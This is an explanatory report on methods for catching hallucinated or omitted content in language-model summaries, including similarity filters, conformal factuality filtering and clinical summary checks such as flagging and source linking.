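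| Sentences the judge reads | 1,000 | 130 |
| Unsupported sentences caught | 40 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Supported sentences flagged | 95 | About 10 |
| Cost if the judge charges $15 per thousand | $15.00 | $2.05 |
| Cost if the judge charges $0.10 per thousand | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| Time, one sentence after another | 30 minutes | 4 minutes |

With the expensive judge, the first stage saves 86% of the cost and prevents most false alarms. But the catch rate falls from 80% to 56%, because the 15 unsupported sentences that the filter cleared never reach the judge. In the library example, the filter would clear both the false visitor figure and the reversed vote. A better judge can't recover these errors, so the combined catch rate can't exceed the filter's 70%.

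Raising the threshold would forward more of them, but also many more supported sentences. At Sinha's 95% target, a judge would have had to read nearly everything in RAGTruth and HaluEval.

Afolabi and colleagues instead recommend using token overlap to remove the most obvious hallucinations and a judge to check the rest, so that the judge still sees close copies with small errors. But at the rates in their table, token overlap would flag fewer than 2% of answers, so it would save almost no judge calls. A stricter threshold would save more, but it could delete sound sentences such as C before the judge saw them.

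The price argument is also weaker than it was. MiniCheck's test cost works out to about two cents per thousand claims, less than the ten cents Sinha gave for a set of scores that included similarity. A developer could run a small trained checker on every sentence and use the language-model judge only for doubtful cases.

Similarity may be more useful for finding evidence than for deciding whether it is sufficient, as in the two-step method from the online course. Every summary sentence then goes to the stronger checker with its closest source sentences. For the false visitor figure, the closest source sentence is the one with the correct number. For the repair bill, the three closest give the two repair costs and the budget, which is all the evidence a capable judge needs. Their similarity scores are too low for the filter to keep the summary sentence, but the search can still find them because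 they score higher than the other source sentences.

An embedding search can greatly reduce the number of comparisons an entailment model makes. For the eight-sentence summary and 40-sentence source in the earlier example, selecting five source sentences for each summary sentence would cut the comparisons from 320 to 40 and add 48 embedding runs. The search helps less when a language-model judge can read a short article in one call, but it could still help with a 14,500-word court judgment.

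A search can miss necessary evidence, such as the earlier line that shows who "he" refers to. It would also tend to select the misleading passages that cause false matches, since these often resemble the statement. But unlike a filter that clears sentences, a search leaves the decision on every sentence to the stronger checker.

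## Deleting claims until the rest is reliable: the cost in content and fluency

One way to make a text reliable is to keep deleting its weakest claims until few errors remain. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, worked out how much to delete for a stated level of reliability. Their method, conformal factuality filtering, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that a reader could check one by one.
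2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be right.
3. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. A language model merges the remaining claims into prose.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method works with any score, including cosine similarity. Like Sinha, they use labelled examples to set the threshold. But Sinha set it to catch a fixed share of hallucinated answers, while they set it so that a fixed share of finished texts contains no errors.

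### What the guarantee covers

For a chosen error level $\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is factual})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

A claim is factual if a chosen reference entails it, and for a summary that reference would be the source. The standard is strict because one wrong claim makes the whole text count as wrong. If errors were independent, each claim in a ten-claim text would need to be right about 99% of the time for the whole text to be right 90% of the time.

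To find the threshold, a developer takes a set of labelled texts and records the highest score given to a false claim in each. A threshold just above that score would remove all the errors from that text. The developer then uses the same ranking rule as Sinha to choose one of these scores. With 30 texts and a target of 95%, the rule selects the highest, so the threshold depends on a single false claim in one text.

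The guarantee assumes that the new text and the labelled texts are exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same mixture of subjects, writers and error types. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the merging step neither adds nor removes a claim.

The probability is an average over texts and over possible sets of labelled examples, so a filter that meets a 90% target overall could do much worse on one subject and better on another. An empty text also meets the standard, since it contains no false claims.

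Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the answers themselves. They scored each claim by how many of five further GPT-4 answers repeated it, so the filter needed no source. On biographies, the share of texts without errors rose from about a quarter to about 80%, but the filter deleted roughly half the claims. On search questions, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting only a tenth.

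### Five claims from the library report

Suppose a language model summarises the library report in five claims, two of them wrong. The scores are invented best-match similarities.

| Claim | Supported? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the Mill Street library. | Yes | 0.93 |
| The library had 41,000 visits last year. | No | 0.91 |
| The library's roof needs repairs costing £240,000. | Yes | 0.88 |
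| The repair bill is more than three times the repair budget. | Yes | 0.56 |
| A charity has offered to run the library. | No | 0.49 |

Raising the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Newly deleted | Claims left | Free of errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Nothing | 5 | No |
| 0.50 | The charity's offer | 4 | No |
| 0.60 | The repair bill | 3 | No |
| 0.92 | The visitor figure and the roof | 1 | Yes |
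| 0.95 | The vote | 0 | Yes |

The first increase removes an error without removing any sound claims. The second removes a sound claim, probably the most useful one, since it explains why the council might want to close the building. The filter removes the wrong visitor figure only when almost everything else is gone.

If this summary were one of the labelled examples, it would contribute 0.91, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A few such examples could push the threshold above 0.9 for every new summary, including those without errors.

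### A score made from cosine similarities

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted the method to answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Their system, Conformal-RAG, scores a claim $c$ using the question $x$ and each retrieved document $d$:

$$R(c)=\max\Big(0,\ \max_d\ \cos\big(e(x),e(d)\big)\,\cos\big(e(c),e(d)\big)\Big)$$

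The first cosine measures how relevant the document is to the question, and the second how close the claim is to the document. A claim therefore scores high only if it closely matches a relevant document. If a claim has a similarity of 0.9 with a document whose similarity to the question is 0.5, it scores 0.45. A claim with a similarity of 0.6 with a document whose similarity to the question is 0.9 scores 0.54, so the filter would delete the better-matched claim first.

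A general summary has no question, so only the second cosine in Conformal-RAG's score remains. The score then reduces to the best match used by the simplest similarity filter and has the same weaknesses. Calibration can't fix them because it moves the threshold without changing the ranking of the claims.

Feng and colleagues report that Conformal-RAG kept up to 60% more good claims than conformal filters that ignore the retrieved documents, with the same guarantee. They also set separate thresholds for different groups of questions, so that good results on one subject can't offset failures on another. A language model labels their calibration claims, which saves work but makes the guarantee depend on that model's accuracy.

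### Measuring what is left

Because an empty text satisfies the guarantee, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also measured how useful the filtered texts were. They used three kinds of material:

- Biographies of 601 people, which a language model wrote from each person's Wikipedia page.
- Competition mathematics problems, with background notes that another model had written.
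- Questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage containing the answer.

The biographies are the closest to summaries, because the model had to condense a source and use nothing else. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, split the texts into claims, labelled them and merged the claims that were kept. On 200 biography claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. It was therefore about as reliable as another student, but the disagreements show that many labels are debatable.

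| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Power | Share of true claims that the filter keeps (one minus the false alarm rate) |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims that survive (one minus the catch rate) |
| Non-empty rate | Share of texts with at least one claim left |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Share of non-empty texts with no false claim |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of texts with enough correct information to answer the request |
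| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among texts that had enough before filtering |

At high targets, all the scoring functions kept a limited share of the true claims, and many texts ended up empty or uninformative.

The last measure is meant to separate the filter's damage from the failings of the original answer. Chen and colleagues found that it always matched or exceeded plain sufficient correctness. This follows from their formulas, which divide the same number of adequate filtered texts by all texts for plain sufficient correctness, but by only the texts that were adequate before filtering for the last measure. The gap between the two was wider for mathematics and search questions than for biographies, so more of the shortfall in mathematics and search came from answers that were inadequate before filtering.

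Sufficient correctness is a loose measure of coverage for a biography, because people can disagree about how much a biography needs to include, whereas a question about a date has one answer. The judgment of what was sufficient also came from GPT-5-nano.

### How much survives at each target

Chen and colleagues present most of their results as charts, but Rehman and Yeh (2026) give exact figures for a cosine-based score in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They applied Conformal-RAG's score to answers built from up to three rounds of document search, where each search can use what the earlier ones found. For each combination of model and dataset, they divided 60 questions 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

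The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. "Fully supported" means every claim left in a non-empty answer had support.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Claims kept | Fully supported | TriviaQA: non-empty | Claims kept | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 29.6% | 74.3% | 84.9% | 69.0% | 86.4% |
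| 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| 92.5% | 20.6% | 12.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 50.1% | 92.4% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On TriviaQA, stricter targets deleted a lot of content but made the remaining answers more reliable. On Natural Questions, they left most answers blank. At the 95% target, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but nine in ten were blank, and more than a quarter of the others still contained an unsupported claim. The remaining claims were also supported less often at the 95% target (82%) than at the 80% target (87%), so the highest-scoring claims were no more likely to be supported than the rest. This comparison is rough because only about three of the 30 test answers in a typical split kept any claims.

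Across both models and all three datasets, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported before filtering. The 95% target raised this to 95.8% to 97.2%, counting blank answers as fully supported, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. The multiple searches don't seem to be the cause of this loss, since in a comparison using a single search, the same target kept 11% of claims and left 21% of answers with any content.

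*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a follow-up from October, let the model decide whether to search again or stop. The next table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on Natural Questions. The last two columns are estimates based on the published shares of claims kept and claims supported.

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Catch rate (estimated) | False alarm rate (estimated) |
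|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 65% | 28% |
| 85% | 63.0% | 46.6% | 78% | 46% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 83% | 58% |
| 92.5% | 35.8% | 23.7% | 89% | 72% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 96% | 87% |

At the strictest target, the filter deleted nearly all the unsupported claims and about seven in eight of the supported ones. If the scores followed bell curves, these deletion rates would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, similar to the 0.72 that Sinha reported for embeddings on HaluEval. With a score that ranks claims this poorly, the filter can meet a strict guarantee only by deleting most of the text.

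Among non-empty answers, the share that were fully supported rose from 65% without a filter to 89% at the 95% target. Results were better on TriviaQA, where 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were still non-empty at that target and 96% of those were fully supported.

In both studies, each model labeled its own claims, and claims it labeled "irrelevant" counted as unsupported. The numbers therefore partly reflect whether claims were on topic. Similarity scores measure relevance more directly than truth.

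One way to delete fewer claims is to lower the promised reliability for difficult inputs, but Feng and colleagues point out that this also reduces overall factuality. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*, criticise existing filters for discarding many true claims and combine scores from several language models instead. Better scores can reduce the loss of true claims at every reliability target, whereas lowering the target keeps more claims only by accepting more errors.

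### When the new texts differ from the labelled ones

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. They calibrated filters for small open models first on GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then on 50 examples from the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of texts without false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics.

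Filtering by some entailment scores stayed above the target when Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but it kept few true claims. When a Llama model wrote the answers, filtering by the same scores fell below it. A developer who switches to a new summarising model should therefore expect to label new examples, even if the documents stay the same.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones written by GPT-5-nano, which had to be plausible enough to pass as the model's own output. The share of error-free texts fell sharply. At the 10% rate, a ten-claim text contains one planted error on average, and a single surviving error breaks the guarantee for that text.

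Reliability returned to the target only when the calibration texts also contained enough planted false claims. But this made the thresholds so strict that many more outputs were empty, especially in mathematics.

These planted errors are a harsher test than ordinary changes in a model's output, because they were written to be convincing. Still, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring errors in the labelled texts, so even a modest rise in convincing errors can matter.

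### Small entailment models as scorers

Chen and colleagues compared entailment models with language models that rated each claim. On biographies, an entailment model that read the whole reference matched or beat the language models at keeping useful content. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

Larger language models weren't reliably better at scoring claims. Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter version did about as well as its 32-billion-parameter version. Asking the model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and combining several ratings of the same claim helped. Asking it to reason step by step or highlight its evidence didn't consistently help.

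Chen and colleagues put the saving from entailment models at more than a factor of 100 in computing operations. Their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens imply less:

| Scorer | Operations (trillions) | Relative to the small entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | 0.49 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 times |

Running the language model five times per claim, as in many of their tests, would raise the ratios to about 147 and 335. The factor of 100 is therefore reasonable for repeated ratings but too high for a single one.

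An earlier workshop paper, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* (2025), found that language models with access to the reference text generally kept more true claims than entailment models. But when the test included planted hallucinations, entailment let the fewest false claims through. The better choice may depend on whether lost content or surviving errors matter more. Neither comparison included cosine similarity, so it is unknown how much more content a developer would keep by replacing it with entailment in a conformal filter.

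### What deletion does to the sentences that remain

Removing one claim can damage others that depend on it. If a filter deleted the first two sentences of the original library summary, readers wouldn't know what "Its" refers to in sentence C. Filters that work on claims can avoid this by having the splitter replace pronouns with names, as Chen and colleagues instructed theirs to do. The merging model can then put pronouns back where they have something to refer to.

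Even when a remaining claim names its subject, it can lack context that the filter deleted. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's before-and-after examples, GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar said that he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filter deleted the mention of polio, but the merged text still says that "despite his condition" he pursued his passion for sports. Readers can guess at a disability because the text calls him a para-athlete, but they can't tell what the condition was.

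Filtering can also remove a premise but keep the conclusion drawn from it. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add up all the integers that satisfy two inequalities. It wrongly identified them as −7 and 7, and so gave the answer 0. The filter removed the false statement about which integers qualify, but kept the next step, that −7 and 7 add up to 0. That arithmetic is correct, so the filtered text meets the guarantee, yet a reader would take 0 as the answer when the correct answer is −15.

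A lost qualification is harder to notice because the text still reads well. When asked when Maggie Pierce joins the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, GPT-4 wrote that she first appears at the end of season 10 but is formally introduced in season 11. The filter kept only the first part. Deleting "the effect disappeared after a month" from a summary reporting that a drug relieved pain would do more harm, even if every remaining claim were true.

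Merging can also introduce problems. Mohri and Hashimoto told GPT-4 to use only the facts provided, but the merged biography of Kumar introduces his Tokyo bronze with "Most notably", a ranking that was not in the first draft. Another merged answer reads "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person, was picked 13th overall", because the model included a trivial claim. These problems are small, but they violate the assumption that merging adds nothing, and a model that adds emphasis could also add a fact or a causal link.

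### Keeping a claim together with its premises

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) try to delete claims without breaking the argument. Their standard, coherent factuality, requires each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, the method removes the riskiest claims, then any claims that depend on them. It uses calibration to choose among the resulting texts so that the whole remaining argument is sound at the promised rate.

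One example is a geometry problem about points on a line. The original answer computes the slope in two ways and continues, "Setting these equal gives". Ordinary filtering deletes the second calculation but keeps the sentence about setting "these" equal, so the reader can't tell what the equation is based on. The coherent version keeps both the calculation and the sentence that depends on it, and deletes a different true claim that the rest doesn't need.

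On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. At that target, 64% of its error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same rate as ordinary filtering, so preserving the argument didn't lead to fewer useful answers.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Without the filtered answers, the model's error rate was 28%.

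| Target | Error rate after ordinary filtering | Error rate after coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 85% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

The difference is largest at the strictest target, where ordinary filtering probably leaves the most gaps. Language models also judged correctness more accurately for coherent outputs than for ordinary filtered ones. The researchers used this accuracy as a stand-in for readability and left studies with human readers for later.

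One simpler method filters claims normally and then deletes any that have lost their premises, but this often removes more than the target requires. Another treats every claim as dependent on all the earlier ones. It kept less of the mathematics answers at most targets, though it did better on a set of verbal reasoning problems. In a summary, it would cut the text off at the first doubtful claim.

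It is unclear whether dependency graphs would help with summaries. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw them for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a person's life rarely follow from one another. News summaries may have the same problem. For example, the claim about the library's repair bill follows from the source, not from other claims in the summary, so it would appear as independent in a graph of logical steps. A summary filter would need to track which sentence introduces a person, explains a reference or limits an earlier statement.

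Readers didn't compare ordinary news or meeting summaries before and after deletion in any of these studies. The test on biographies from Wikipedia pages comes closest, but a language model judged whether enough information remained, and nobody rated how well the merged texts read. No study included a count of the errors that merging adds. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the retained claims alongside the merged text so users can check that they match.

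## Clinical summaries: rare errors, omissions and flagging

Health systems increasingly use language models to draft notes and discharge summaries, where one wrong sentence can change a patient's treatment. But most sentences in these drafts are correct, so even a fairly accurate filter would delete many more true statements than false ones, and some of those true statements would matter as much to the patient as the errors.

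### How common the errors are

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found 191 unsupported sentences among 12,999, a rate of 1.47%. Of these, 84 were "major", meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

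The doctors also looked for relevant statements that the notes had left out. They found 1,712 among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), 286 of them major. The two percentages have different denominators, so averages per note are easier to compare:

| | All, per note | Major, per note |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Omitted transcript sentences | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

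Error rates look far higher in studies that count whole summaries. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Reviewers found invented information in 42% of the summaries, relevant omissions in 47% and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. Only 33% had no errors.

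The gap between 1.47% and 42% is mostly a matter of units. The primary care notes averaged 29 sentences, and if each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, the share of notes with at least one such sentence would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{29}\approx 35\%$$

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of that variation probably comes from the same difference in counting.

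Some of the emergency department errors also came from the study's setup. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations filled in a redacted passage. One of these was the most dangerous error, a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Other hallucinations, such as follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged (11 cases) and advice on when to return to hospital (7 cases), would be just as likely with complete notes.

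### What a filter would do at these rates

Let $\pi$ be the share of sentences that are unsupported, $c$ the filter's catch rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. The filter's precision is then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 2% of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and a filter catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It removes 16 of the 20 unsupported sentences and 98 of the 980 supported ones, so only 14% of its deletions are correct. The share of unsupported sentences in the remaining text falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

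The 80% and 10% are assumptions, but the error rate can come from real notes. The table applies the same filter to different notes. Its last two rows are based on individual experiments by Asgari and colleagues, on the assumption that each produced an average number of sentences.

| Notes | Unsupported per 1,000 | Caught | Sound sentences deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate of 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
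| All 18 experiments | 15 | 12 | 99 | 11% |
| Model lists facts before writing | 75 | 60 | 93 | 39% |
| Refined prompt with fixed headings | 4 | 3 | 100 | 3% |

Having GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing was meant to organise the details, but it made the notes much worse. A filter would have been most useful on those notes. The refined prompt produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes, so the same filter would delete about 30 correct sentences for every hallucinated one.

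At the overall error rate of 1.47%, a filter that catches 80% of errors would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% for half of its deletions to be right. The tests on news summaries give no evidence that similarity filtering can do this. If the scores of sound and hallucinated sentences follow bell curves of equal width, even the filter assumed earlier needs an AUROC of 0.93, and the highest figure for BERTScore in *TRUE* was 0.84. With an AUROC of 0.84, a filter that catches 80% of errors would also flag about 28% of sound sentences, and only 4% of its flags would be right.

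The kinds of error in clinical notes also make an 80% catch rate optimistic. Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 56 wrongly negated something said in the consultation or failed to negate it, and these appeared mostly in the treatment plan. Embeddings often give such reversals a high similarity, as the tests on clinical instructions showed. If a filter missed all 56, it could catch at most 71% of the errors. A reversal can differ from the record by only one word. For example, one of the emergency department summaries gave the result of a HINTS examination (an eye-movement test for patients with vertigo) as positive when it was negative.

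### No direct clinical test

No clinical study seems to have measured how many unsupported summary sentences a similarity filter catches and how many sound ones it removes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes a fact-checker that splits both the summary and the patient's record into short statements and compares them one to one, using cosine similarity alongside rules for numbers, negation, timing and logical implication. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Those figures describe the whole system, so they give no error rate for a cosine threshold.

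Two other studies give indirect evidence. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared automatic scores with human annotations of summaries for patients with HIV. Scores developed on ordinary text agreed well with the annotators but depended too much on how closely a summary copied the notes. Most scores worked best when computed for one summary sentence at a time against a small amount of relevant source text, which supports checking sentences individually.

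The other study shows that a general similarity score can reveal little about whether a clinical detail is right. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) had models summarise German reports of operations to remove blood clots from the brain. Most models had a BERTScore of 0.81 or 0.82 against the radiologists' summaries. But when the models gave the number of times the surgeon had passed the catheter through the clot, Mistral's was right in 76% of cases and Google's Gemma 2 in only 41%. The BERTScores compare whole summaries with human-written ones, so a filter that scores individual sentences might do somewhat better.

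### What a deleted sentence can cost

The assumed filter, applied to all 450 primary care notes, would remove 153 of the 191 unsupported sentences, but also 1,281 sound ones. Each note would lose nearly three sound sentences on average, on top of the four or so relevant statements it already lacked.

The effect on patients depends on what the lost sentences contained. If the filter caught major hallucinations at the same rate as the rest, it would remove about 67 of the 84. Deletion would then create more major errors than it removed if over 5% of the lost sentences were important enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Of the statements that GPT-4 itself omitted, 17% were that important. The lost sentences could be less important on average, since some would repeat information elsewhere in the note, or more important, since the model had selected them for inclusion.

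A missing statement can harm a patient just as a false one can. One emergency summary left out the concern that a patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol (paracetamol). A filter that deleted a correct sentence about the overdose would leave the next doctor with the same gap. That could delay needed treatment, while an invented overdose could lead to unnecessary treatment.

Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician score each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67, invented information 0.42 and contradictions 0.70, so most errors of every kind were minor. Only three scored 4 or more, the level for possible permanent harm. One was the invented stroke. The other two were omissions, one of the activation of the hospital's emergency stroke procedure and one of a patient's eye pressure measurement.

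A similarity filter's false alarms would also follow a pattern, because the filter tends to delete sentences that combine several findings, as it did with the library's repair bill. In a clinical note, a sentence that combines symptoms, test results and history may be the doctor's assessment of what is wrong.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

A similarity filter can't find omissions, including those it causes. Two methods from 2026 start from the source and check for content missing from the summary.

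Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, use old discharge summaries to learn what doctors consider worth including. They collected records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its notes and the doctor's account of the stay. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the doctor's account stated its content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model to predict, from a sentence and its context, whether a doctor would include it.

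For a new patient, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary. A language-model judge checks whether each one appears in the AI-written draft, and the system lists the ones that are missing. Because the judge checks at most 100 sentences, its cost doesn't grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries without knowing which method had produced the suggestions. In the comparison method, GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence in the record.

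| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Real omission, according to at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Real omission, according to both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with at least one that both accepted | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The clinicians disagreed on about half of the 141 suggestions that at least one of them accepted, so what counts as an omission is partly a matter of judgment. The review measured how many suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the system missed. It probably misses many, because its top 100 sentences contained only about 52% of those labelled as worth including. A model that learns from doctors' summaries may also learn to omit what they habitually leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often lacked patients' social circumstances,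 normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary includes one particular fact. They change that fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model. In one example, "nearly three quarters" of schools performing well becomes "nearly two thirds". If the summary contains the original figure, the change should make it less probable, and if the summary omits the figure, little should happen. For a summary $S$, a source $X$ and an altered source $X'$, the measure is

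$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X')$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small $\Delta$ suggests an omission.

The test used 80 pairs of summaries of non-clinical meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included the chosen fact and the other left it out. The measure's AUROC, averaged over up to three alterations of each fact, was 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the language model. The best alternative, an entailment model, reached 0.64. An adapted version of a method that compares the embeddings of source and summary reached 0.50, which is no better than chance.

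Some of the signal came from wording, since rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also made the summary less probable. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone also has to choose the fact to test, which is the problem OmitEHR addresses. The two could be used together, and either could check whether a filter had deleted important facts from the draft, though neither study tried this.

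### Flags and links instead of deletion

A wrong sentence can also contain information the reader needs. In an example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The blood test that would show whether control had worsened had not yet been repeated.

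Deleting this sentence would remove both the false reason and the true dose increase. Flagging it would keep both and warn the reader, who would then have to search the record to find which part was wrong. Linking it to the record entry about the dose would give the reader the real reason immediately.

Flagging sentences instead of deleting them keeps correct ones in the summary, but someone has to check the false alarms. On the primary care notes, the assumed filter would raise about three flags per note, and only about one in nine would be correct. Readers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking, or trust unflagged sentences too much. Using a language model to raise the flags may not solve this. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports that such judges missed real hallucinations and flagged ones that did not exist.

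Linking needs no threshold. The software finds the most relevant source sentences for every summary sentence, and the reader decides whether they support it. Earlier systems of this kind usually left unsupported sentences without a link. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, link those too, a practice they call error-tolerant attribution. A wrong sentence can lead to a passage that contradicts it, to a near match that differs in some detail, or to the place where the information should have been. They sorted the unfaithful sentences from 45 summaries of interviews and meetings this way:

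| Best available link | Share of unfaithful sentences |
|---|---|
| A passage that contradicts the sentence | 11% |
| A near match with a different detail | 36% |
| The place where the information would be expected | 36% |
| No relevant passage | 17% |

Nearly half of the errors therefore closely resembled something in the source. A similarity filter would tend to keep them, but a link would take the reader straight to the source passage that shows the error.

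### Do links help people catch errors?

Ernst and colleagues asked four research students to judge 76 summary sentences, some with the linked source sentences highlighted and some without. No student saw the same document twice. The researchers repeated the test on a smaller set, with two annotators and highlights chosen by Google's Gemini 2.0 instead of by people.

| | Time per sentence | Balanced accuracy |
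|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 108 seconds | 78% |
| Highlights chosen by people | 76 seconds | 82% |
| No highlights, smaller test | 118 seconds | 77% |
| Highlights chosen by Gemini | 86 seconds | 68% |

Good highlights reduced the time by 30%. Accuracy was also four points higher, but with so few sentences that could be chance. Gemini's highlights saved almost as much time, but accuracy was nine points lower. The annotators found them less focused because they often spanned several paragraphs. A reader who trusts a poorly chosen passage may also stop looking for the right one.

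The people who chose the human highlights could see a written explanation of each error, so they knew which passage showed the error. A working system would not have these explanations. The Gemini result is a better guide to what a hospital could expect today, though it comes from only 14 documents and none of the tests involved doctors or patient records.

Similarity may be a reasonable way to choose source passages. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, used either sentence embeddings or an entailment model to link 30 sentences from human-written news summaries to their sources. Three analysts judged that the embeddings found better support, especially when the software showed three source sentences instead of one. An entailment model also chose passages poorly in the study by Ernst and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.09 against the human choices, compared with 0.61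 for Gemini. Neither comparison measured whether embedding-based links help readers catch more errors.

Checking flags takes time, even with good links. If each of the three flags per note took 76 seconds to check, as in the test with human highlights, a clinician would spend about four minutes on them. By comparison, nurses using a Taiwanese system for writing handover notes took between one and just over two minutes, on average, to review and correct an entire draft.

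### Showing the recorded value instead

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that system, which runs in three hospitals in Taipei Medical University's network. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts most sections of the note that a nurse passes to the next shift. During early testing, the developers also had Gemini extract each patient's vital signs from the nursing records. It sometimes added an average body temperature that the records did not contain.

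A similarity filter would probably have kept the average temperature, since it closely resembles the recorded ones. The developers instead told the model not to add new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model for that section and displayed the recorded values directly.

This removes the chance of a generated error in those numbers without deleting any information. It works only for data that the hospital already stores in a usable form, and a reading that someone entered wrongly will still be wrong. The model still summarises X-ray reports and other free text, where the developers found it more reliable.

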